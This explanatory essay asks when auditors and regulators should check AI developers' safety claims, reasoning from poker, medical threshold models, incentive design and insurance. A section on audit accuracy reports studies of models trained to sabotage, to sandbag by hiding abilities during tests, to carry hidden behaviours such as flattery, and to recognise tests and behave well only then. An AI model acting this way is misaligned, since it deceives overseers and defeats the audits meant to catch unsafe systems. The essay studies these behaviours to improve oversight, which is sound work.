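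A regulator acting for the public should use the social figure. If V is $1 billion and the other costs are negligible, a K of $100 million gives a threshold of 10%, while a K of $20 million gives 2%. A regulator who accepted the developer's estimate of $100 million would skip worthwhile audits whenever the probability of a bluff was between 2% and 10%.

Security risk is harder to price because a leak of trade secrets or model weights would be rare but potentially very costly. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that in March attackers stole an API key, which lets software use a model, from the auditor METR and ran up $600,000 in charges before anyone noticed weeks later. The damage was limited because the key was for public models and METR was not paying for the credits. Stealing a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed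 would have been much more serious. Secure testing environments could reduce this risk, but Brundage and colleagues report that trials involving Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had used only small systems that were not in production.

Publicly challenging a developer can also harm an evaluator politically. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. An evaluator that loses the trust of one political party may find it harder to get access or funding for its next audit. This harm belongs in K if the evaluator suffers it whatever the audit finds. If the evaluator suffers it only after raising a false alarm, the expected harm depends on how often audits raise false alarms.

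Developers control part of K. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". This protects secrets and so lowers the security risk, but it also makes auditors work longer to reach the same conclusion. If restrictions raise K from 1 to 5 in the running example, the threshold rises from 1% to 5%, and an auditor who puts p at 3% will no longer check the claim. A developer with something to hide can therefore avoid an audit without refusing it, by making it slow and expensive. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes about access quickly, so that developers gain less from prolonging them.

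### What a false claim would have cost

V is usually smaller than the worst harm a system could do, because it is an expected loss that depends on how likely the harm is without a warning and how much of it a warning could prevent. Suppose a false claim hides a flaw that has a 20% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage. If acting on the audit would prevent half of that damage, V is 100. If nobody has the power or the will to act on the finding, V is zero and the audit is not worth paying for.

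Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. Audit methods are also having difficulty keeping up with the technology, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* If a correct finding would avert 100 units of loss over a year but an update makes it irrelevant after three months, V is closer to 25 and the threshold rises to 4%.

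For the worst harms, V can be so large that the threshold is close to zero. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. If catching a false claim removed a one-in-1,000 chance of such a loss, V would be $16 billion. A $1 million audit would then break even at a one-in-16,000 chance that the claim was false. No auditor can be that sure a developer is right, so auditors should check every claim of this kind.

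Many people distrust this reasoning because it can justify almost any expense. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep increasing the reward until its expected value exceeds the contents of the wallet. An auditor could similarly justify any audit by imagining a bad enough disaster.

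The estimates are also close to guesswork, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a one-in-1,000 chance. If the true figure were one in a million, V would fall from $16 billion to $16 million, and the threshold would rise from about 0.006% to about 6%. Reasonable people could disagree by that much, so the decision to audit could depend on whose estimate the auditor uses.

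Auditors can often avoid this problem by calculating how large V must be to justify an audit. If they know K and have an estimate of p, an audit is worthwhile whenever V is greater than K / p. With a p of 10% and a K of $1 million, V only has to exceed $10 million. An auditor might be confident that a serious failure of a widely used model would do at least that much damage, without knowing whether the true figure was a billion dollars or a trillion. This helps much less when p is tiny, because the audit is then worthwhile only if V is enormous.

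Weil points out that insurers have priced and covered risks that had no history of losses, such as early satellite launches and nuclear reactors. They could charge more where evidence was thin. However, Weil accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could pay. Competition between insurers would do little to reveal the correct price of a catastrophe that would bankrupt them all.

Extreme stakes can raise K as well as V, because an audit that exposes model weights to theft might itself contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose that catching a false claim removes a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, while each audit creates a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster through a leak. If the disaster would mean a loss of a million units, V is 100 and the leak adds 1 to the audit's ordinary cost of 1, so the threshold is 2%. If the loss would be a billion units, V is 100,000 and K is 1,001,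 for a threshold of about 1%. The threshold never falls below 1%, the ratio of the two probabilities, however large the disaster. An auditor who counts the worst case in V but not in K will audit too much and take too little care over security.

### When there are too few auditors

There aren't enough people to audit every claim about a catastrophic risk, even if every claim deserves it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable AI systems. They put METR's staff at between 21 and 50, and that of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at between 15 and 20. Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. More money would help. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of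 work in 2026. But Kahn notes that the AI companies often attract the best candidates with lucrative offers.

Demand for auditors is also growing quickly. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. If they all look for auditors at once, fees will probably rise, and less experienced firms may take some of the work.

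With a fixed budget, an auditor should spend each dollar where it prevents the most harm. An audit prevents an expected loss of pV and costs K, so the auditor can rank claims by pV / K and work down the list until the money runs out. This ratio is the same as p divided by K / V, so it measures how far a claim exceeds its own break-even probability. (If individual audits are large compared with the budget, another combination may do slightly better, because the money left over might not cover the next audit on the list.)

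The three claims in this table are illustrative.

| Claim | p | V | K | Break-even probability | pV / K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives correct billing advice | 30% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 3 |
| A coding agent will not delete customers' files | 5% | 100 | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| Safeguards block help with biological weapons | 2% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 10 |

All three claims are worth auditing if the budget allows. With only 2 units to spend, the auditor should check the biological safeguards, even though this claim is the least likely of the three to be false and costs twice as much to audit as either of the others. That audit prevents an expected loss of 20 units, while spending the same amount on the other two would prevent only 8. An auditor who began with the claim most likely to be false would check the billing advice first and prevent an expected loss of 3.

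A shortage of auditors raises the probability that justifies an audit. If an auditor only has time to check claims with a ratio of 5 or more, the claim about deleting files is worth auditing if p is at least 5%, five times what would be enough if auditors were plentiful. Training more auditors would lower this threshold towards 1%.

The ranking depends on the accuracy of its estimates, and V is usually the least reliable of them. If the loss averted in the biological case were 300 units instead of 1,000, its ratio would fall from 10 to 3 and it would tie for last place. An auditor who isn't confident in the estimates could reserve part of the budget for claims with a high p, where an audit is more likely to find a problem. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors already consider how much they will learn as well as the expected risk. For example, an audit that tests a new kind of access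 could make later audits cheaper.

### Who gets the benefit

A poker player who calls a half-pot bluff collects the 150 chips. When an auditor catches a false safety claim, the benefit V goes to the people who would otherwise have been harmed. A regulator acting on their behalf should count all of V, but a private auditor has to consider whether its fee covers its costs. If the fee is the same whether or not it catches false claims, the auditor earns less by working carefully, because careful work costs more.

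Who pays the auditor matters too. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors currently depend on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they evaluate. An auditor in that position gains nothing from V and may lose its next contract by finding a problem. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because securities issuers could shop around for a favourable rating.

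Paying auditors a bounty for every false claim they catch would make their position more like a poker player's. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) show how this could backfire. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses whether to use good detection methods, which cost 1 unit more than poor ones. Good methods catch unsafe companies 60% of the time, and poor ones never do. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to cut corners. Over time, both groups copy whatever works best for their peers.

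Suppose companies have learned to behave safely when they face a good auditor and unsafely when they face a poor one. The government can pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from any that miss a violation. Each auditor's net income is then as follows.

| Payment scheme | Good methods | Poor methods |
|---|---|---|
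| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to all, withdrawn after a missed violation | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, good auditors have nobody to catch, so they pay for their methods and earn nothing. They then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. Under the second scheme, good auditors keep their payment because the companies they oversee behave safely, while poor auditors lose theirs because unsafe companies get past them. The payment has to exceed the 1 unit that good methods cost. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, many but not all auditors then invested in good methods.

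If the payment is too high, auditors keep investing where the risks are low and slow down companies that society would prefer to let move quickly. The scheme also requires the government to be able to monitor AI companies itself, so that it can find violations that auditors missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may not want to enter a business in which one missed violation could ruin them. Their numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the incentives work, so 1.2 units does not translate into any actual fee. The result is still a good reason to doubt that bounties alone would sustain careful auditing.

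The government could also do the audits itself. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, proposes that government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the outset, with private verifiers in a supporting role at most. The examiners would then have no client to please. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts. Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator with the same detection rate as good private auditors would deter more unsafe behaviour, but would also slow down more low-risk companies.

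### The case for insurers

Weil, who is also a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that insurers should do the job. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license private verification organisations and require the largest developers to hire one. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, which would then compete to be lenient. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would pay the resulting claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the customer to a competitor.

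This puts the insurer in nearly the same position as a poker player who risks their own chips. If a policy covers all 100 units of V in the running example, the insurer breaks even on an audit at a bluff probability of 1%, just as society does. If the policy covers only 10 units, the insurer's threshold rises to 10%, and it will skip many audits that society would want. Weil also expects insurers to charge higher premiums for systems that are hard to evaluate, which can discourage developers from using secrecy to make audits difficult.

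Supporters of licensed verifiers believe regulation can handle the conflict of interest. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, favours government licensing with rules on financial independence and criticises an OpenAI proposal to let developers retain their own auditor. Avani Desai, whose company sells AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors under the White House agreement. Weil replies that policing verifiers would require a public body with enough expertise to question their technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would need private verifiers much less.

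The insurance proposal depends on insurers' willingness to take part. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers pulling back from AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification has to come first, because it would give insurers the information they need to offer coverage. Weil answers that insurers could hire the same specialists as a verification organisation would, and that some already cover losses from chatbot errors. For the proposal to work, the law also has to make developers pay for the harm they cause. In comments on a California policy report, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for an accident has little to insure.

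Catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose catching a false claim would avert an expected loss of a million units, but the insurer would go bankrupt after paying 100. With a K of 1, society breaks even on an audit at a one-in-a-million chance that the claim is false, but the insurer breaks even at 1%. The insurer therefore has too little reason to audit the claims with the highest stakes. Weil acknowledges this and calls for public oversight of extreme risks. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Weil also suggests making every leading developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators already must after a reactor accident. According to a similar proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this would give developers a financial reason to monitor one another. They would know more about the technology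 than most outside auditors, but they would be inspecting their competitors' secrets.

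## Audits that can miss a false claim or condemn a sound one

The 1% break-even probability in the running example depends on the auditor never being wrong. Unlike a showdown in poker, an audit can clear a false claim or condemn a true one.

The detection rate, s, is the chance that an audit exposes a false claim. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that an audit condemns a true claim. A perfect audit has an s of 100% and an f of zero. Real audits miss some false claims and condemn some true ones. These errors raise the bluff probability at which an audit becomes worthwhile, and create a higher probability above which it stops being worthwhile.

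### What doctors do with an unreliable test

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for how likely a disease must be before treating a patient is better than not treating. In 1980 they extended it to cases where the doctor can also order a test that is sometimes wrong. The doctor then has three options: do nothing, test and follow the result, or treat without testing.

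De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain how this produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. Treatment is not justified below the lower threshold even if the test is positive, and it is justified above the upper one even if the test is negative. The test is useful only between the two, where its result can change what the doctor does.

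For a regulator, a false safety claim is the equivalent of the disease. Accepting the claim is equivalent to doing nothing, auditing it is equivalent to testing, and blocking the system without an audit is equivalent to treating at once. Blocking a system whose safety claim was true is like treating a healthy patient, and it loses F. We assume that blocking a system whose claim was false averts the same loss, V, with or without a prior audit.

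Suppose for a moment that no audit is available. Accepting counts as zero, as before, and

Expected value of blocking = pV − (1 − p)F

This equals zero at p = F / (V + F). With the illustrative values V = 100 and F = 20, the regulator should block when p is above 16.7% and accept when it is below.

The same formula helps when nobody can estimate V or F. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest that doctors start from the probability and work out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify treatment. In one of their cases, a patient with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has a 6% chance of developing an infection. Antibiotics are then justified only if failing to treat an infection would be about 16 times as bad as treating a patient who didn't need it, and they judge that it would not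 be. A regulator who puts p at 10% can likewise ask whether letting an unsafe system through would be at least nine times as bad as blocking a safe one.

### The two thresholds for an audit

Now let the regulator order an audit and follow the verdict. If the claim is false, the audit exposes it with probability s and saves V. If the claim is true, the audit condemns it with probability f and loses F. The regulator pays K, the full cost of the audit, either way, so

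Expected value of auditing = psV − (1 − p)fF − K

Setting this equal to zero, the value of accepting, gives the lower threshold. Auditing beats accepting when

p > (K + fF) / (sV + fF)

Setting it equal to the value of blocking gives the upper threshold. Auditing beats blocking when

p < ((1 − f)F − K) / ((1 − f)F + (1 − s)V)

With a perfect audit, these formulas give the running example's thresholds of 1% and 95%. If the audit instead catches 60% of false claims and condemns 5% of true ones, with K still at 1, the lower threshold rises to 2 / 61, or about 3.3%, and the upper one falls to 18 / 59, or about 30.5%.

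The table shows the total result of applying each policy to 1,000 claims with these illustrative numbers.

| Share of claims that are false | Accept all | Audit all | Block all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −780 | −17,600 |
| 10% | 0 | 4,100 | −8,000 |
| 40% | 0 | 22,400 | 28,000 |

In the middle row, 100 claims are false. Auditors catch 60 of them, which saves 6,000 units. They also condemn 45 of the 900 true claims, which loses 900 units, and the audits cost 1,000. In the bottom row, auditors miss 160 of the 400 false claims, which loses more than blocking all 600 sound systems would.

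False alarms matter most when p is low, because nearly all the claims are then true. Raising f from 5% to 20% more than doubles the lower threshold, from 3.3% to 7.8%, but reduces the upper one only from 30.5% to 26.8%. Missed detections matter most when p is high. Raising s from 60% to 90% increases the upper threshold from 30.5% to 62.1%, but reduces the lower one only from 3.3% to 2.2%.

Higher stakes lower both thresholds. If V is 1,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the 60% audit is the best choice only when p is between 0.3% and 4.3%. Above 4.3%, the 40% of false claims that auditors would miss are too dangerous, and the regulator should block the system without an audit. Auditing every claim about a catastrophic risk therefore makes sense only if a false claim is unlikely or the audit is very good.

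These thresholds leave out the possibility that an audit may show the developer what to fix, allowing the system to be released later. A regulator who blocks the system on suspicion alone doesn't provide that information. Where repair is likely, auditing therefore remains the best choice at a somewhat higher p than the formula gives.

### When suspicion is not enough

If the audit catches only 10% of false claims and f stays at 5%, the lower threshold rises to 18.2% and the upper one falls to 16.5%. An audit is worthwhile only when p is above the lower threshold and below the upper one, which is now impossible. The regulator should accept the claim if p is below 16.7% and block the system if it is above, without paying for an audit.

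An audit this weak is never the best option, however suspicious the regulator becomes. Each percentage point of p adds 0.11 units to the expected value of auditing but 1.2 units to that of blocking. By the time p is high enough for auditing to beat accepting the claim, blocking is better than either.

There is a simple way to check whether an audit can ever be worthwhile. It has its best chance when p is F / (V + F), because accepting and blocking are then equally good and the regulator most needs help choosing between them. Putting that value into the formula for auditing shows that the audit is worth its cost only if

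s − f > K/V + K/F

In the running example, the right-hand side is 1% plus 5%, so the detection rate must exceed the false-alarm rate by more than six percentage points. The 60% audit meets this condition with a gap of 55 points, but the 10% audit, with a gap of 5, does not. If s and f are equal, the auditor condemns false and true claims at the same rate, so the verdict contains no information and has no value.

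Depending on the law, a regulator may be unable to block a system without evidence from an audit. There is then no upper threshold, and even the 10% audit is worth paying for when p is above 18.2%. But if 30 of 100 claims are false, that audit catches only three. A claim that passes is still 29% likely to be false, so a pass provides little reassurance. Replacing the 10% audit with the 60% audit at the same cost would raise the average net saving from 1.3 units per claim to 16.3.

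### What deeper audits can find

One way to raise s is to give auditors more time and access. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define differ mainly in how much of each auditors get.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, without its inner workings, and some related internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
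| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
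| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that the system's designers had never considered |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and can catch a company that reported only its favourable results.

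Auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes, but Brundage and colleagues write that they are "less likely to be able to detect fraud". A single value of s can hide this difference. In an earlier example, an auditor saw a 3% chance that a developer was lying and a 7% chance that it was sincerely wrong, so p was 10%. Suppose a basic audit catches 60% of mistakes but only 10% of lies, with K at 1 and f at 5%. It would catch 45% of false claims overall and be worth 2.6 units, more than accepting or blocking.

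Then a whistleblower contacts the regulator, and the estimated chance of a lie rises from 3% to 13%. This doubles p to 20%, but s falls to 27.5% because most false claims would now be lies, which the basic audit usually misses. The basic audit is worth 3.7 units, while blocking the system is worth 4. A deeper audit that costs 5 units and catches 60% of both lies and mistakes would be worth 6.2. Before the tip, it would have been worth only 0.1.

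The regulator therefore needs to consider what kind of falsehood it suspects as well as how strongly it suspects one. A basic audit is a sensible response to suspected carelessness but a much weaker response to evidence of deceit, even though such evidence often persuades people to demand an audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest higher levels of audit where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

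### How often auditors find a planted flaw

Doctors know roughly how accurate their tests are. De Rooij and colleagues report that rapid genetic tests for tuberculosis detect 73% to 91% of the cases that a slower laboratory culture would find, and give false alarms for 2% to 4% of people without the disease. No comparable figures exist for audits of AI developers, because auditors rarely learn which claims were false. Researchers have instead planted flaws and asked people to find them without being told where the flaws were. Most of these exercises test how well people find hidden faults in a model, which is only part of auditing a safety claim.

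The best result comes from an audit of models that were not trained to hide their flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to work against Anthropic's interests and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher had two hours to sort the five, using reports from an automated auditing program, and correctly identified all three bad models and both harmless ones. The program's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three bad models, because clear evidence in individual conversations was lost among thousands of others.

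A perfect score on five models is weak evidence that an auditor is accurate. An auditor with a detection rate of only 37% would find three out of three about one time in 20, and one with a false-alarm rate of 50% would clear both harmless models a quarter of the time.

Results were much worse when the people who planted the flaw also tried to defeat the auditors. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team that included staff from Britain's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three had odd but harmless habits meant to attract suspicion. After 160 hours, the auditors had caught one of the two bad models and condemned all three harmless ones. More access and another 80 hours raised the number of correct classifications from one to two. Taylor and colleagues warn that five models are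 too few to give reliable rates, but the exercise shows that the same audit can miss a bad model and condemn harmless ones.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a larger set of 56 models, each given one hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An automated investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the most useful extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but much less often on models that had learned it from examples. The same audit can therefore have a very different s depending on how the model learned the behaviour, which the auditor usually does not know.

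These percentages are not quite the detection rates in the formula, because the investigator had ten guesses for each model and every model had something to find. With no harmless models in the set, Sheshadri and colleagues could not measure false alarms, and an auditor who condemned every model would have looked excellent. The investigator also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a newer one might do better.

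Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful figures for the formula in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, because they measured detection and false alarms together. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated them while trying to reach a wrong conclusion without getting caught, producing 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors performed 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each, AI assistance and the ability to run experiments. They then rated how likely each record was to have been sabotaged.

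The ratings barely separated sabotaged records from honest ones, with medians of 54% and 40%. Condemning every record rated 54% or higher caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly condemned 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% caught 82% of the sabotaged records but condemned 73% of the honest ones. The next table applies these rates to the running example, with K at 1.

| Audit | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Where auditing is the best choice |
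|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1% to 95% |
| Illustrative good audit | 60% | 5% | 3.3% to 30.5% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, higher bar | 51% | 31% | 12.6% to 20.4% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, lower bar | 82% | 73% | 16.1% to 18.8% |
| Illustrative weak audit | 10% | 5% | Nowhere |

Both versions leave only a narrow range, which would vanish if audits became much more expensive. No range is left once K reaches about 3.3 units with the higher bar, or 1.5 with the lower. At a p of 10%, even a verdict against the developer would raise the estimate only to about 15.5%, still below the 16.7% at which blocking becomes worthwhile, so the regulator would have good reason to ignore the audit it had paid for. The verdict is even weaker when sabotage is rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of records were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the records that auditors condemned would actually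 be sabotaged.

The true rates could be better or worse than this. The auditors rated a sabotaged record above an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but the margin of error runs from 37% to 77%, so they may have done no better than chance. They had much less time than a real audit would allow, and some had little experience of AI safety. On the other hand, they knew that about half the records were sabotaged, which a real auditor would not know. The researcher also knew the honest result before trying to distort it, which a real saboteur might not.

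Auditors were even worse at saying what was wrong, fully identifying a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have done so. If a regulator will act only on a specific, correct explanation, the detection rate in the formula should be closer to 17% than to 51%. Hiring more auditors can help. Two who each caught 60% of false claims would together catch 84% if their mistakes were unrelated. But auditors tend to miss the same things, and 16 of the 33 planted flaws were missed by every human who examined them.

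AI auditors may be more promising than human ones. GPT-6 Astra rated the sabotaged record higher 74% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 73% of the time, although neither could run experiments. Fable fully identified 32% of the flaws. The sample is too small to rule out that the models were no better than the humans. Even so, similar accuracy at a fraction of the cost would widen the range in which audits are worthwhile, because a lower K reduces the required gap between s and f.

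Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests. They imagine a model with a 50% chance of being untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy model would misbehave at random in 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would reduce that chance to less than one in 20,000. If it could recognise a test and behave well until the test was over, passing would leave the chance at 50%. METR (2026) raised this worry when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It broadly agreed with the assessment, but its main disagreement was about how sensitive the company's tests were, partly because the model might have recognised them. METR also knew of minor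 misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

### When experts disagree

An auditor of a safety case has to judge an argument as well as test a model, and there is little evidence on how well people judge such arguments. The closest measurement concerns research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for new studies, then tested whether AI models could predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model matched their preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

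The 92 pairs were the easier cases, in which a researcher felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. Baig and colleagues found that the ten researchers' first impressions agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and only strongly held views counted.

How often experts agree limits how accurate they can be. If two experts independently find the right answer with probability a each, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. These figures don't transfer directly to audits, because the researchers did not judge any safety cases, and choosing the better of two proposals is partly a matter of taste, whereas a safety claim is true or false. But an auditor's verdict on an argument about future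 risk involves similar judgement. A regulator would learn something about f and s by giving the same safety cases to two audit teams that cannot confer, since frequent disagreement would mean that at least one team is often wrong.

### Why doctors want more certainty than the formula does

Even a regulator with good estimates of all these quantities might not follow the formula, just as doctors often do not. De Rooij and colleagues found five studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Calculations based on the harm from the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of having tuberculosis was below 20% to 50%.

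In one of the studies, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5%. The researchers also asked them to estimate the harms, and the threshold calculated from those estimates was 2.8%, almost the same as the 2.7% calculated from published research. The health professionals understood the individual risks well enough, and the difference appeared when they combined those risks into a decision.

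One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. When the Rwandan calculation included regret and financial cost, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%, which closes part of the gap. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) argue in *The threshold model revisited* that the formula should let decision-makers weight the two kinds of harm differently. Under Pauker and Kassirer's original formula, a doctor with a calculated threshold of 2.5% would have to weight the harm from unnecessary treatment 13 times as heavily to reach 25%.

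De Rooij and colleagues doubt that the doctors are simply wrong. The calculations counted deaths and illness but left out many other harms. Treating everyone with a 3% chance of tuberculosis would put great strain on a poor country's clinics, and a patient with a 5% chance probably has some other disease that the doctor should look for first. Including these harms might bring the calculated thresholds close to the ones doctors use.

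There seems to be no similar survey of AI regulators, but the same gap could arise among them. A regulator that blocks a sound system visibly harms a particular company, which will complain. If it accepts a false claim, the developer shares the blame, and the harm may never happen. After a disaster, the pressure can reverse, because people ask why the regulator allowed the system, while few notice the benefits lost when a safe system is delayed. A regulator's threshold could therefore be too high before the first serious accident and too low after it.

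The formula can help show whether a gap is an error. In the running example, blocking beats accepting above 16.7%. A regulator that refuses to block below 50% is acting as if F were 100 units instead of 20, and someone can ask what the other 80 units are. F should include the public's loss if developers would stop sharing information voluntarily after a wrongful block, but not officials' embarrassment. If nobody can name a public loss of about that size, the threshold is probably too high.

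Mistakes in the formula's inputs can also produce a gap. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice when the disease is defined by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, such as another blood clot. A regulator could make the same mistake with the earlier example of a flaw that has a 20% chance of causing 1,000 units of damage, for which V came to 100. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safeguard has this flaw. The expected saving from a warning is 10 units. If the regulator instead sets p to the 2% chance of actual damage but leaves V at 100, which counts the 20% twice, the saving appears to be only 2 units, and a worthwhile audit may seem not worth doing.

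Correcting one mistake can even make decisions worse if another mistake was offsetting it. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease. A doctor who does this but also demands a high probability before treating may end up treating roughly the right patients.

The tuberculosis comparison concerns treatment, which corresponds to blocking a system. The threshold for testing can be far lower. De Rooij and colleagues cite a study that presented doctors with imaginary patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, the doctors' choices implied that they would treat without a test result only if the probability of tuberculosis was above about 80%. Given the accuracy of a rapid genetic test, however, testing was worthwhile from 8% upwards. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold was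 3.4% and the testing threshold was below 0.1%.

A regulator can therefore reasonably demand strong evidence before blocking a system and still order audits on fairly slight suspicion, provided the audits are accurate. In the running example, the 60% audit is worthwhile once p reaches 3.3%. A regulator that waited until p reached 20% would be acting as if each audit cost about 11 units instead of 1.

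## How the threshold changes when developers expect to be audited

The thresholds so far assume that the auditor can estimate p, the probability that a safety claim is false, but cannot change it. That is reasonable for tuberculosis, because patients don't become more likely to have the disease when doctors stop testing for it. But developers can learn or guess how often auditors check their claims, and some may lie more when they expect to get away with it.

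### Rain and speeding

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts two everyday decisions. Someone without an umbrella only needs to know the chance of rain to decide whether to stay at home, and that chance doesn't depend on who owns an umbrella. A driver deciding whether to speed has to think about the police, who patrol more where they expect more speeding. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather, and finds examples in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations.

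A regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose each audit costs 1 unit (K) and each false claim caught saves 100 units (V), as in the running example. The regulator audits all 1,000 claims it receives and finds that five are false, which puts p at 0.5%, below the break-even probability of 1%. The audits cost 1,000 units and saved 500, so the regulator stops auditing. But some developers may have told the truth only because they knew they would be audited. Once the audits stop, those developers can lie without being caught, so p may rise above the 0.5% on which the regulator based its decision.

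Comparing p with the threshold still works for a single claim, provided the estimate of p reflects how developers behave now. It can fail as a standing policy because the policy changes p.

### How often good players bluff and call

Poker players have the same problem. When a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100, the caller's break-even probability is one third. If the caller knows that 30% of such bets are bluffs, the caller should always fold, and the bettor can then profit by bluffing with every losing hand. At 40%, the caller should always call, and every bluff loses 100 chips. A bettor whose opponent can work out their habits therefore does best to bluff on exactly one third of these bets, which makes calling and folding equally good for the caller.

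The caller's best rate depends on the bettor's gains and losses. A bluff wins the pot, P, when the caller folds and loses the bet, B, when the caller calls. If c is the share of bets the caller calls, then

Expected value of a bluff = (1 − c)P − cB

A bluff's expected profit is zero when the caller calls with probability c = P / (P + B), where P is the pot before the bet and B is the bet. For a pot-sized bet, that is one half. If the caller calls less often, the bettor can profit by betting with any hand. If the caller calls more often, the bettor has a reason to stop bluffing, and the caller then mostly loses money to strong hands.

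The two rates form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The Card Player column gives the equilibrium rates for a range of bets.

| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets to call |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the pot | 17% | 80% |
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
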